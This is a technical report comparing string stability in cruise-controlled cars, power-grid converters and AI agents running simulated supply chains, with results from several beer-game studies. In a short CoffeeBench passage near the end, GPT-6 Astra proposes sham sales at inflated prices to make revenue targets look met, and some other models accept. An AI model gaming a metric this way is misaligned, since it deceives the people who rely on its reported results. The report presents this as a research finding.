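Measurement error makes the pass mark harder to set. In the worked example, the car's gain is 1.12 at its worst frequency, which a test would easily detect. At a period of 80 seconds the gain is only 1.014, so a swing of 1 metre per second grows by little more than a centimetre per second. A rule with a 2 percent tolerance could still let a disturbance grow by 22 percent over ten cars and by a factor of 2.7 over fifty. Regulators could require makers to aim for a gain below one where the physics permits, but at very slow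 swings the gain of any car that follows another has to approach one.

Makers also keep their algorithms secret, and Ciuffo and colleagues say this is why outsiders understand commercial ACC so poorly. An external test avoids this problem because it needs only the speeds of two cars and reveals no code. Gunter's team fitted models to production cars in much the same way.

Software updates weaken that solution, because a maker can change the weights after the test. The EU regulation on automated vehicles already links each approval to an identification number for the software that affects the approved characteristics. If string stability became one of those characteristics, a maker that changed its following behaviour would have to account for the effect on the gain. ACC on its own has no such link, because regulators treat it as a comfort feature and hold the driver responsible for what the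 car does.

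## Incidents between different makers' converters on power grids

A grid operator can refuse to connect a wind farm until its owner shows how the controls will behave alongside the equipment already there, a power no road authority has over a car joining a queue. Still, equipment that worked well alone has oscillated once connected, and in one case the oscillation caused damage within a fifth of a second. In the best-documented incidents, one plant's controls interacted with the cables and capacitors around them rather than with another maker's controls. These incidents are strong evidence that coupling can cause instability, but weak evidence on whether differences between makers add to the danger. Calculations and joint tests suggest that such differences can add to it.

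### How a converter controls current

Wind turbines, solar panels and high-voltage direct-current (HVDC) links connect to the grid through converters, which produce an alternating voltage by rapidly switching semiconductors. *Survey of real-world grid incidents* (Wachter, Gröll and Hagenmeyer, 2023) describes the usual layers of control. One part tracks the timing of the grid's voltage. A fast inner loop compares the measured current with a target and corrects the current within milliseconds. A slower outer loop sets that target to hold the power or voltage at the desired level.

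The current from one converter changes the voltage that its neighbours measure. They respond by changing their own currents, which changes the voltage at the first converter. The converters therefore affect each other, unlike a line of cars in which each reacts only to the car ahead.

Delay can turn this exchange into an oscillation. Suppose a controller imitates a resistor by drawing more current whenever the voltage rises, but acts 0.2 milliseconds late. That delay is a hundredth of a cycle at 50 hertz, which hardly matters, but a quarter of a cycle at 1,250 hertz. Just above that higher frequency, the current runs partly against the voltage, so the converter feeds energy into the oscillation instead of absorbing it. Engineers call this negative resistance.

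### Texas, 2009

NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, described an October 2009 incident in *Sub-Synchronous Interaction between Series-Compensated Transmission Lines and Generation* (2011). A wire failed on a 345-kilovolt line, and protection equipment switched the line off as intended. That left two wind farms, with about 300 turbines and a capacity of 485 megawatts, connected through a single 80-mile line. A series capacitor cancelled half of this line's inductive reactance so that the line could carry more power.

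Energy can swing between a capacitor and an inductance at a natural frequency. For this line alone, that frequency would be 60 × √0.5, or about 42 hertz, but the inductance of the turbines and transformers lowers it. *SSCI Studies using EMTP* (Bainy, 2022) puts the oscillation at 20 to 30 hertz. Within 200 milliseconds, or four to six swings, the voltage passed 1.5 times its rated value and damaged turbines. It peaked at about 1.95 times the rated value. The capacitor's bypass operated 1.5 seconds after the first line switched off.

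According to NERC, later studies found a resonance between the turbines' generators and the capacitor, which the converter controls made worse. The capacitor had no controller, so a difference between two makers' controls could not have been the cause. A change in the grid triggered the resonance by leaving the turbines connected only through the capacitor.

### Offshore links and other oscillations

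BorWin1, which brings power ashore from the German North Sea, was the first HVDC system to connect a wind farm through a small, separate alternating-current grid at sea. Buchhagen, Rauscher and colleagues (2015), in *BorWin1*, report that converters can resonate with the natural frequencies of such a grid, and that the usual planning methods were insufficient. The problem appeared in 2013 as the wind farms fed in more power.

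Wachter and colleagues describe what appears to be the same event, which caused a link outage. The cables' higher capacitance, compared with overhead lines, lowered the resonant frequency. Offshore grids also lack the ordinary loads that would absorb some of the oscillation's energy.

Their survey includes other incidents at very different frequencies:

| Place and date | Frequency | Circumstances | Result |
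|---|---|---|---|
| Northern China, 2012 | 6–8 Hz | Wind farm on a line with a series capacitor | Several turbines switched off, which ended the oscillation |
| France–Spain HVDC link, 2015 | 1,700 Hz | A particular combination of grid layout and strength | The link shut down |
| HVDC link in China, 2017 | 1,270 Hz | Several lines had been disconnected | The link kept running |
| German offshore link, around 2017 | 1,500–1,800 Hz | Switching in the onshore grid | Distorted current until a control update |

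In the 2017 Chinese case, investigators found negative resistance at high frequencies. It came from the control delay combined with a feedforward term, which passes a measurement straight into the command.

Some cases did involve converters acting on one another. In 1995, Swiss electric locomotives interacted through their supply network, and the resulting currents triggered their emergency systems. At large solar plants, inverters connected in parallel oscillated at 420 and 780 hertz. In a Dutch neighbourhood around 2000, every solar inverter complied with the grid code, the technical conditions for connection, but their combined distortion exceeded the permitted level. None of these problems was attributed to a difference between makers.

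### The impedance test

Engineers can predict many such oscillations from impedance, the size and timing of a voltage ripple relative to the current ripple that causes it. Admittance is the inverse. If Z is the grid's impedance and Y₁ and Y₂ are the admittances of two converters at the same connection point, the test uses

L = Z × (Y₁ + Y₂).

A voltage ripple makes the converters draw a current ripple, which flows through the grid and changes the voltage again. If L equals −1, the returning ripple matches the original, so the oscillation sustains itself.

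Suppose the grid acts as a resistance of 10 ohms at its resonant frequency, and each converter acts as a negative resistance of 15 ohms around that frequency. At resonance, L is 10 × (−1/15) = −0.67 with one converter and −1.33 with two. Plotted over all frequencies, L traces a circle from zero, through its value at resonance, and back to zero. An oscillation dies away with one converter, because the circle doesn't reach −1, but grows with two, because the circle then encloses −1.

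The energy flows lead to the same conclusion. At a ripple of 100 volts, the grid absorbs 1,000 watts and each converter supplies 667. One converter cannot sustain the oscillation, but two supply more power than the grid absorbs, so the oscillation grows. This can happen even when the converters are identical and each is stable both on its own and as the only converter on this grid.

This test assumes that the grid is stable without the converters, and that each converter is stable when connected to an ideal voltage source. A maker may confirm the second condition in its own tests and still miss the oscillation, because an ideal source keeps its voltage fixed whatever current the converter draws.

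### How mixing can create an oscillation

A mix of converters can be less stable than a group made up entirely of its worst converter, because one converter can move the grid's resonance to a frequency where another has negative resistance. Mixing cannot do this to a line of cars in which each car responds only to the one ahead.

For example, suppose maker A's converter damps oscillations below 1,250 hertz and adds energy to those just above that frequency. Two of these converters are stable on a grid that resonates near 1,000 hertz. Two of maker B's converters are also stable, because they never add energy to an oscillation. But B's filter raises the grid's resonant frequency. If one converter from each maker shares the grid and the resonance moves to 1,600 hertz, A's converter adds energy to the oscillation, which grows if the rest of the system absorbs less energy than A's converter supplies.

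Makers can prevent this without seeing one another's designs if each converter stays within its own limit. Stojanović, Cvetanović and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Impedance Specifications for Grid-Connected Converters*, compare several such limits for converters at a shared connection point. One of them, originally for direct-current systems, requires that at every frequency

real part of (Z × the converter's admittance) > −M,

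where M is the converter's share of a total budget of at most one. Stojanović and colleagues divide the budget in proportion to rated power. In the example with two equal converters, each has a share of 0.5 and fails with a value of −0.67. If each had a negative resistance of 25 ohms instead of 15, its value would be −0.4. Both would pass, and together they would reach only −0.8.

With alternating current, each impedance is a two-by-two matrix, and the stability test depends on the eigenvalues of the matrices' sum. These generally can't be found by adding the eigenvalues of the individual matrices. Stojanović and colleagues use Gershgorin's theorem, which confines the eigenvalues to circles calculated from the matrix entries. Each entry of the summed matrix is the sum of the corresponding entries for the individual converters, so each converter can again have its own limit.

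A stricter rule requires every converter to be passive, meaning that it absorbs energy from an oscillation at any frequency. Any number of passive converters is stable on a passive grid. This rule is the closest equivalent to requiring every car to have a gain of at most one. Control delay makes the rule hard to meet at high frequencies.

The budget rule can reject combinations that would have been stable, and it only works if the grid impedance is known. A limit calculated for the Texas grid with both lines in service might not have protected the turbines after one line was lost, so the operator has to check the limit against every plausible outage.

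### Studies with sealed models

A grid operator needs to know how a converter responds, but the converter's maker wants to keep the control software secret. Makers therefore supply sealed models, which operators can run in a simulator without seeing the code. The operator combines these models in an electromagnetic transient simulation, which calculates voltages and currents in very short time steps. Engineers can also measure a converter's impedance from outside, as *Measured impedance characteristics of solar inverters up to 1 MW* demonstrates.

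Cheng's *Managing system oscillations in the ERCOT system* describes how the Texas grid operator checks for conditions that could repeat the 2009 incident. The operator first identifies the combinations of outages that would leave a plant connected to the grid only through a series capacitor. It then calculates how the plant and the grid respond at each frequency, and runs detailed simulations of the cases that look dangerous.

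Such studies are reliable only if their models are accurate. Wachter and colleagues report that after the France–Spain shutdown, none of the makers' software models reproduced the 1,700-hertz oscillation. Investigators reproduced it only with physical replicas, which are copies of the real control cabinets connected to a simulated grid. Vogel reports that Britain's National HVDC Centre aims to hold a replica of every HVDC control system in its network and plans to host 28.

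Replicas are expensive, and even software models can be hard to get. The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG) warned that only a few areas of the United States collected detailed models when plants applied to connect. By the time an operator needs a model, the maker may have dropped the product or gone out of business.

Grid codes do not rule out these interactions if they only require each device to be tested separately. Wachter and colleagues cite criticism of measuring a device's distortion on a distortion-free supply. On a real grid, the device's controls can amplify distortion that is already there. Similarly, testing an automated car behind a leader that never changes speed would not show whether the car amplifies speed changes.

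### InterOPERA

Direct-current grids with several terminals make these studies more urgent, because stations from different makers would share the same cables. *Assessment of interoperability in multi-vendor VSC-HVDC systems* (Despouys, Rault and colleagues, 2018) describes the first attempt at a systematic investigation of the problem. Its successor, InterOPERA, runs from January 2023 to April 2027 with European funding, according to EMTP's *InterOPERA Enabling Interoperability of Multi‑Terminal Multi‑Vendor HVDC Grids*. The partners include four HVDC makers, two wind turbine makers and eight grid operators. CORDIS's *Enabling interoperability of multi-vendor HVDC grids*, which covers the period to June 2024, states that HVDC systems from different makers were not interoperable.

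The partners are writing common specifications for functions, interfaces and models. They are also negotiating a cooperation agreement that defines each company's responsibilities. One task force covers patent risks, and a legal review covers the EU's rules on cooperation between competitors. Car makers that wanted to exchange controller models would probably face similar questions.

*Testing models and physical CP replicas prior to interaction studies* (2026) reports that seven makers supplied models and replicas to InterOPERA's requirements. Two laboratories, at Delft University of Technology and the French grid operator RTE, ran the sealed models together in two simulation programs without numerical conflicts. This made possible the project's first interaction tests with several makers.

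The replicas worked in two real-time simulators, but only with one maker's equipment at a time. A real-time simulator must finish each calculation step before the control cabinets need the next value, and the laboratories were struggling to do that with several makers' replicas connected. *Special Report for SC B4* (Pathirana, Dennetiere and colleagues, 2026) summarises an InterOPERA study that shortened the step by up to about 24 percent for a single HVDC scheme. The report still lists secrecy as one of the main obstacles to sharing detailed models.

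InterOPERA has shown that sealed software models from competing makers can run together, a necessary first step. It has not yet shown this for the physical controls, and the France–Spain incident is a good reason not to rely on software alone.

*Development of guidelines and HIL simulation on the control and protection scheme* (Kasuga, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes joint tests by a team that included the Japanese makers Toshiba, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric. The team connected control hardware to a simulated grid without requiring makers to disclose their designs in full. Some effects appeared only when equipment from several makers ran together, and the team developed countermeasures. This is the most direct evidence that single-maker tests miss some problems, although mismatched signals or protection settings can also cause them without a growing oscillation.

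### What grids can do that roads cannot

A grid operator knows which plants are near each other and can study that exact combination at that site before connecting another. Cars end up driving behind one another by chance, and the same combination may never occur again, so a vehicle rule has to work for any combination, as a limit on each car's gain does.

The operator can also change the grid between the controllers. NERC's suggested remedies include filters, adjustable series capacitors and relays that bypass a capacitor when an oscillation starts. Nobody can install a damper between two cars from different makers, but a specially controlled car can smooth the traffic behind it.

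A converter can also disconnect and stop exchanging power in a fraction of a second, whereas a car whose cruise control switches off is still in the lane. But disconnection can spread the problem. In Britain in 2019, a lightning strike set off an oscillation in a large wind farm's controls, and the grid lost 737 megawatts of wind generation. Wachter and colleagues report that about 1.1 million customers lost power in the blackout that followed.

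The comparison with vehicle strings also fails at a more basic level. In a string-unstable line, a disturbance grows from car to car, but in the grid incidents the oscillation grew over time because the connected system as a whole was unstable. Converters at a shared connection point have no first or last member, and their admittances add, whereas the gains of cars in a one-way line multiply. Grid incidents are therefore more relevant to vehicles that respond to those both ahead and behind than to ordinary cruise control.

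Two-way influence also means that a bad design can harm the machines that use it. In Texas, the turbines that fed the oscillation were among the equipment it damaged, whereas a car that amplifies disturbances mostly harms the people behind it.

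## Experiments with AI agents in supply chains

A supply chain resembles a line of cars more closely than a power grid does, because orders pass in one direction, from each firm to its supplier. When AI agents run simulated supply chains, their orders often swing far more than customer demand. Much of this swing comes from the agents' own erratic ordering, and only part of it comes from a disturbance that grows as it moves up the chain. None of the experiments below measures order swings in a chain that mixes AI models from different makers, so they cannot show whether differences between makers add to the swings.

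### The beer game

The bullwhip effect is the tendency of orders to swing more widely at each step up a supply chain, from the retailer to the factory. Researchers and business schools have studied it since the 1960s with the beer game, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player receives an order, ships what it can from stock and decides how much to order from its supplier or, in the factory's case, how much to produce. Orders take a week or two to arrive, and deliveries usually take two more. Each case of beer in stock typically costs a player $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1. Players cannot talk to one another, and only the retailer sees customer demand.

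Even a sensible player can amplify a change in demand. Suppose customers start buying 8 cases a week instead of 4, and the retailer wants enough beer in stock and on order to cover four weeks. Its target rises from 16 cases to 32, so that week it orders 24 cases, 8 to replace what it sold and 16 to reach the new target. The wholesaler sees orders jump from 4 to 24 and may respond in the same way on a larger scale.

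Human players make the swings worse by giving too little weight to goods they have already ordered. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) cites two classic experiments. Sterman's subjects gave goods on order only 34 percent of the weight they gave goods in stock, so they kept ordering to fill a shortage that their earlier orders already covered. Croson and Donohue found that the swings still grew when every player knew how demand varied.

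### The cruise control equation with stock instead of distance

The similarity to a line of cars is exact in one standard model. Helbing, in *Production, Supply, and Traffic Systems*, describes a supplier that adjusts its delivery rate according to

change in rate = (1/T) × [stock shortfall/τ + β × (customer's rate − own rate) − ε × (own rate − normal rate)].

Here T measures how slowly the supplier adapts. A supplier with a small τ reacts strongly to a shortfall in stock, and the weights β and ε set its response to the other two differences.

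This is the standard model of adaptive cruise control, with the stock shortfall in place of the gap and the customer in place of the car ahead. The weights correspond to k₁ = 1/(Tτ) and k₂ = β/T, and the time gap to h = ετ. Putting these into the condition for string stability, k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2, gives

ετ × (β + ε/2) ≥ T,

which is also the condition that Helbing derives for a chain that does not amplify. Each supplier settles down on its own whenever β + ε is positive, so individual stability again guarantees very little.

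A supplier that tries to hold its stock constant has ε = 0. It corresponds to a car that keeps a fixed distance, and it amplifies disturbances for the same reason. With β = 0 and ε = 1, the condition becomes τ ≥ 2T, which has the same factor of two as the condition for cars that respond late. *Supply and Production Networks* relates a larger β to forecasting further ahead, which makes the chain steadier.

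Helbing cautions that only the mathematics is shared, and that real production often forms a network instead of a line. The beer game also differs because a supplier that runs out of stock delivers late, which changes the customer's stock and therefore its next order. Influence then runs in both directions, so multiplying the gains of the separate stages no longer describes the chain.

Most experiments report a bullwhip ratio, the variance of a firm's orders over time divided by the variance of customer demand. Variance scales with the square of the gain, so a stage with a gain of 1.2 at every frequency would multiply the variance by 1.44.

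### Cheaper than students, but erratic

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the costs of supply chains in which language models ran all four firms with those of student teams at Georgia Tech. In the best version, the agents used a small Qwen model (Qwen-3 4B according to the main text, Qwen2.5 3B according to an appendix table), had access to current customer demand data and had a spending limit. Their costs over 20 weeks averaged $652, 80 percent less than the student teams' average of $3,207.

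The comparison with the mean overstates the agents' advantage over a typical team, because several student teams did very badly. The median team spent $1,735, and the agents spent 62 percent less than that. The best team spent $695.50, almost as little as the agents. GPT-5 mini without any help spent a third less than the student mean but more than the median team.

The agents' costs also varied widely between identical games. Long and colleagues ran a 25-week game 30 times with the same demand and instructions. The Qwen agents averaged $1,585 per game, but their worst game cost $2,847. GPT-5 mini averaged $3,927, with a worst game of $8,644. A firm that judged these agents by their average cost would miss the risk of a much more expensive run.

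### Injected variation and amplification

Long and colleagues call the growth of this spread "agent bullwhip". They compare each firm's orders in a single week, such as week 15, across the 30 games, starting with the retailer and moving up the chain. The spread was small at the retailer and largest at the distributor and the factory. It also grew over time within each firm, as early differences changed the stock and backlog on which later orders depended.

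Agent bullwhip concerns differences in orders between games, while the ordinary bullwhip effect concerns swings from week to week within a single game. A fixed rule with no randomness produces the same orders in every game, so it has no agent bullwhip, but it may still strongly amplify swings in demand. The spread between games can also increase further up the chain when no disturbance is growing, because each agent adds its own randomness.

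Long and colleagues' theoretical model makes the distinction precise. Each firm forecasts demand by giving a weight λ to the newest order, aims to hold θ weeks of forecast demand, and misses that target by a random amount with variance σ². If all firms are equally erratic, the variance between games at the kth firm is at least

2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ).

The factor of 2 appears because a firm that orders one case too many this week orders one too few the next, so each mistake disturbs two orders. Γ is the amplification from one firm to the next, and each σ² is variation that a firm adds. The table gives this lower bound for σ² = 1, first with no amplification and then with θ = 3 and λ = 0.2.

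| Amplification Γ | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 2.6 | 2 | 7.2 | 20.7 | 55.9 |

In the first row, the variance quadruples up the chain even though no firm amplifies the fluctuations it receives. Growing variance is therefore not enough to show string instability.

Long and colleagues also held customer demand at 4 cases a week. The agents' orders still differed between games, and the differences again grew upstream. This shows that the agents create variation themselves. But agents ran all four firms, and each could have added variation of its own, so the result does not show how much of the growth came from amplifying variation in the orders they received.

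Placing one agent between scripted firms would separate the variance it creates from the variance it passes on. With perfectly steady incoming orders, any variance in the agent's own orders comes from the agent. If the experimenter then adds a known swing to the incoming orders, the extra variance shows how much variance the agent passes on. Car researchers in Germany did something similar by accident when one car's speed kept swinging behind a steady leader.

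### Sampling, spending limits and training

Long and colleagues tried setting each order to the AI model's most common answer from 10 samples, and then from 100, but the games still differed widely and still had extreme orders. They conclude that the problem is a poor ordering policy, such as overreacting to a backlog, and that more samples mostly repeat the same mistake. In their mathematical model, taking the most common answer reduces σ² but leaves Γ unchanged, so the remaining randomness still grows as it moves up the chain.

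A spending limit worked better because it blocks panic orders directly. In the 20-week game, it cut costs by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini and 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3 percent for the Qwen model. The limit helped the Qwen model much more in the longer game, where extreme orders had more time to do damage.

| Qwen agents, 25-week game | Mean cost | Standard deviation as share of mean | Worst of 30 games |
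|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| With spending limit | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Trained as one shared model | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

The limit in the longer game was twice total customer demand, which a real firm would not know in advance. A limit set too low would stop a firm from responding to a genuine rise in demand.

The Qwen model trained by playing many games with random demand. Training made decisions more likely if they led to lower costs than in comparable games. A single model learned from the experience of all four firms, and a separate copy then ran each firm using only that firm's own information.

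When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone, the chain performed worse than with no training. They attribute this to the lack of system-wide feedback. But their most successful shared model also learned from each firm's own costs, so pooling the firms' experience in one model may have mattered more than training on a shared cost figure.

The failure of separate training is the result most relevant to products from different makers, because competing firms are likely to tune their agents separately. But all four models started from the same base model, so they differed only in their training.

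### MANGO Arena, stage by stage

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three small reasoning models, GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, in a supply chain game. One model runs all four firms in the chain, from the retailer through the distributor and factory to the supplier. A game lasts 12 periods, and customers want about 12 units per period, give or take 3. An order normally arrives three periods after a firm places it, and firms lose any sales they can't fill.

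Amar compared the models with two scripted rules. The pass-through rule orders exactly what the firm's customer has ordered. The base-stock rule, which is the textbook method, forecasts demand and orders enough to restore a target level. Each ran with three sequences of customer demand, called seeds, both in normal conditions and with a fire that stopped the supplier's production for three periods.

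In normal conditions, the base-stock rule produced bullwhip ratios of 5.8 at the retailer, 13.9 at the distributor, 33.2 at the factory and 40.9 at the supplier. GPT-6 Luna produced 12.7, 16.6, 17.1 and 13.1 at the same firms. Each ratio compares a firm with the final customers, so dividing it by the previous firm's ratio gives the growth at that stage.

| Who runs the chain | Retailer | Distributor | Factory | Supplier |
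|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through rule | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Base-stock rule | 5.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 4.9 |

The base-stock rule amplifies variation in orders at every stage. It has no randomness, so all of that variation originates in customer demand. With GPT-6 Luna, nearly all the variation is already present in the first agent's orders. With DeepSeek, the retailer orders erratically and the variance roughly doubles at each later stage.

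Luna's retailer is erratic because it orders in batches. One typical sequence was 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12, 0, which has a variance of about 91. Demand stays between 9 and 15, so its variance cannot exceed 9. Luna ordered nothing in 60 percent of its decisions in normal conditions, although the game has no fixed cost per order that would make batches worthwhile.

Luna's flat profile could mean that the later agents pass on orders unchanged, but the averages also fit a chain in which every agent passes on a third of the variance it receives and adds about 12 times the variance of customer demand. That chain would give ratios of 12.7, 16.6, 17.9 and 18.3, which are close to the measured figures given how much those vary between seeds. If so, each agent damps the variance it receives, and a rule that limits only amplification would miss the variance it adds.

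### Reruns that changed the result

Amar then repeated the games with a fire, using the same demand and instructions. No calls to GPT-6 Luna failed in either run, so the differences came from the model's random sampling.

| Demand seed | Retailer, run 1 and run 2 | Factory, run 1 and run 2 | Supplier, run 1 and run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 and 13.6 | 88.6 and 132.6 | 8.0 and 134.2 |
| 2 | 6.3 and 8.5 | 6.9 and 113.4 | 6.6 and 94.2 |
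| 3 | 14.2 and 14.3 | 83.1 and 52.2 | 94.2 and 28.0 |

The supplier's ratio for the first seed rose 17-fold, while the retailer's ratios barely changed. Similar variation at the bottom of the chain can therefore lead to steady or erratic ordering at the top.

The reruns gave different results, so three seeds support only limited conclusions. In the second run, the fire appeared to raise the factory's ratio from 17.1 to 99.4. In the first run, the ratio was 63.6 without the fire and 59.5 with it. Some calls failed in the first run without a fire, but the gap between 63.6 and 17.1 is still a reason to treat Luna's flat profile as provisional. In both runs, Luna and DeepSeek amplified more than the pass-through rule at every stage, and DeepSeek amplified more than the base-stock rule.

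The failed calls caused a different error. When a model returned no answer, the software recorded an order of zero, which looked like another batch. This happened in 22 of DeepSeek's 288 decisions in the first run. Seven calls still failed after Amar tripled the output limit, because the model used all of its output on hidden reasoning before giving an order. Makers that connect their agents would need to agree on what a missing order means.

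### Smoother orders from larger models

Joo and colleagues tested four models in a four-stage beer game, and all four ordered much more smoothly than Sterman's rule for human players. In normal conditions, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol had average bullwhip ratios below one at every stage, while Sterman's rule reached 3.76 at the factory in the same game. A ratio below one means that a firm's orders swung less than customer demand, although swings may still have grown from one firm to the next.

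Although ordering was smooth, these chains cost 4 to 77 percent more than chains run by a well-tuned scripted rule, mainly because the two Claude models held more stock.

Better models may explain part of the contrast with MANGO Arena, but the games also differ. Joo and colleagues told their agents how demand varied and asked them to minimise the cost of the whole chain. In MANGO Arena, each firm tried to maximise its own score.

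The ratio also exaggerates the contrast because it divides by the variance of customer demand. In MANGO Arena, an agent that alternates between orders of 0 and 24 has an order variance of 144, at least 16 times the variance of its customers' demand. In Joo and colleagues' game, daily demand varies between 0 and 8, and an agent that alternates between orders of 0 and 8 has a ratio of 2.4. Both agents alternate between ordering nothing and ordering double their average. A fair comparison of the studies would need separate figures for injected variation and amplification.

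### Sharing information

Long and colleagues told every agent the current customer demand, which reduced costs by 7 to 38 percent for all four models they tested this way. Sharing demand resembles a radio message from a platoon leader, since each firm can see the original change instead of its customer's reaction to it. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped GPT-4o mini but made the more advanced models do worse than with current demand alone.

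The evidence on sharing stock levels is mixed. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran each version of a 20-period beer game 32 times. When agents could see stock and backlog throughout the chain, the variance of their orders fell in every chain made up of a single model.

| Model running all four firms | Mean variance, alone and with sharing | Median variance, alone and with sharing |
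|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.4 and 20.2 | 18.7 and 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.4 and 17.7 | 12.3 and 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.5 and 40.4 | 23.1 and 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 31.4 and 13.7 | 13.9 and 11.9 |

For the GPT models, the median fell much less than the mean, so sharing data mainly prevented extreme games. However, agents that saw the whole chain were also asked to make "globally optimal decisions", which may account for some of the improvement.

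*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) found a less consistent effect with 11 older models. When people share stock data, the variance of their orders falls. The paper's main table lists only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini as reproducing this fall, although the appendix also reports a significant one for LLaMA-70B. The results for GPT-4 and Qwen-32B were in the opposite direction. Upstream agents sometimes destabilised the chain even when those downstream used the shared data well. Long and colleagues likewise found that data on stock and goods in transit gave little benefit and often worsened the bullwhip effect.

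In MANGO Arena, agents used a public message board mainly to share their orders, stock and forecasts. Their orders still swung widely, but Amar has not yet run the games without the board, so the board may have prevented even wider swings.

### A warning that reaches every firm at once

Joo and colleagues also gave their agents a typhoon warning. The simulated storm had a 50 percent chance of closing the port between the factory and the importer for three days. Four days after the first warning, an update raised the chance to 70 percent or lowered it to 30.

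Under the first warning, the importer stood to lose 12 units. A proportionate response would be for the importer alone to order half that number, six extra units. Most agents ordered more, and retailers and wholesalers also stocked up, although the port did not supply them directly.

| Model | Extra orders by the whole chain, relative to the proportionate response | Rise in expected cost due to the warning |
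|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.9 times | 3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.8 times | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 times | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.4 times | 16% |

The first column covers games in which the update raised the risk. The cost increases for the two GPT models could be due to chance, but those for the two Claude models occurred in all ten demand sequences. Sonnet's importers kept ordering during the closure, when nothing could arrive, and its wholesalers drained the importers' stock. Sonnet also gave the least weight to goods already on order, a weakness Sterman also found in people.

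A shared warning disturbs every firm in the chain directly, as a hill disturbs every car in a line. This causes problems even when the firms follow a scripted rule. The warning made almost no difference to the chain's cost when only the importer added the proportionate buffer, but the expected cost rose by about 10 percent when all four firms added it, because the downstream firms pulled stock away from the importer before the port closed. Smooth ordering in normal weather did not protect the chain against this.

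### One stronger agent among weaker ones

Jiang and colleagues found that putting a more capable agent into a supply chain can increase the swings. They placed one reasoning model among three simpler models from the same company, using either DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-5 with GPT-4.1. This differs from a string of cars that each react only to the one ahead, where replacing a car with one that has a lower gain at every frequency can never increase the swings.

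When the agents shared no information, using a stronger model for the wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer lowered that agent's own costs but raised the variance of orders and the total cost of the chain. Using a stronger model for the retailer brought moderate improvements. Using the stronger model for all four agents clearly helped.

Jiang and colleagues explain that the stronger agent still underweights goods on order and uses its ability to reduce its own costs. This need not contradict the rule for cars, because an agent that controls its own costs better may still react more sharply to incoming orders, which would give it a higher gain. Shortages also let a supplier affect its customers, so the chain is not strictly one-way. Either way, a company cannot assume that upgrading its own agent will make the chain around it more stable.

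### Models from different companies

There is reason to expect that the choice of companies matters. When Jiang and colleagues compared the GPT and DeepSeek versions of each chain, DeepSeek's orders varied significantly less in 9 of 12 comparisons. The difference disappeared when the stronger model ran all four firms. But neither these chains nor those of Long, Amar or Joo combined the two companies' models.

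*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) puts different companies' models into one supply chain. Six agents run two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers for 90 simulated days. The model under test runs one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 normally runs the other five firms. As the tested roaster, Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, about $15,900, followed by GPT-6 Astra with about $14,400. These scores are net income, so they don't show whether swings in orders grew along the chain.

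In one part of the experiment, behaviour did depend on which models were paired. When both roasters had a revenue target, GPT-6 Astra proposed selling goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both would appear to sell more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 always refused, while other models often accepted. Testing either model with only one partner could have missed this difference.

A study of order swings would need to run the same demand through uniform chains of each model and through mixed chains. Judging by the spread among Luna's six games with a fire, reliably detecting a 50 percent difference in the factory's bullwhip ratio would take about 20 games per line-up. Two models can fill four positions in 16 ways, so testing every line-up would take about 320 games. Amar's whole pilot cost less than a dollar, so with small models such a study would probably cost less than 20 dollars. Others could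 also use the traces that Sugiura and colleagues have published to calculate how orders varied in chains that have already run.

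## Which conditions carry over to networks of AI agents

A car maker can certify how its product follows other cars because the signal between cars is a number, tests can find the limit of a car's response to it, engineers roughly know the delay, each car follows one other car, and the controller behaves on the road as it did in the test. An AI agent that only places orders in a supply chain game meets some of these conditions. Agents that exchange text, call tools and delegate work to one another may meet none. These agents could also correct errors too late, at least in theory, but makers can't rule out that danger by certifying one product at a time.

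### Five premises behind the gain rule

The gain per stage is the ratio of two swings, so both must be numbers on the same scale. Orders and prices meet this condition, but for text a researcher has to invent a scale. Scoring a true answer 0 and a false one 1, for example, leaves no score for an agent that declines to answer. Multiplying gains also assumes that halving a swing halves the response. This is roughly true of cars when speeds change only a little, but changing one word in a message to an agent may alter nothing or reverse its answer.

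A language model can also answer the same message differently each time, so a hundred good answers do not rule out a far worse one next. Ordinary software around the model can impose the missing limit, as the spending limit did in the supply chain games.

Delays are longer and less regular with AI agents than in a car. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, Du and Chan (2026) assume that a model makes a new decision every few seconds or minutes. Slow computation, the connection to a remote server and failed calls can lengthen the interval between decisions.

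In a line of cars where each responds only to the car ahead, a disturbance never returns to the car that caused it, so the gains multiply along the line. An AI agent may ask three others for help, and one of them may consult the agent that asked. The disturbance then returns to its source, and stability depends on whether the whole network settles, as it does for converters on a power grid.

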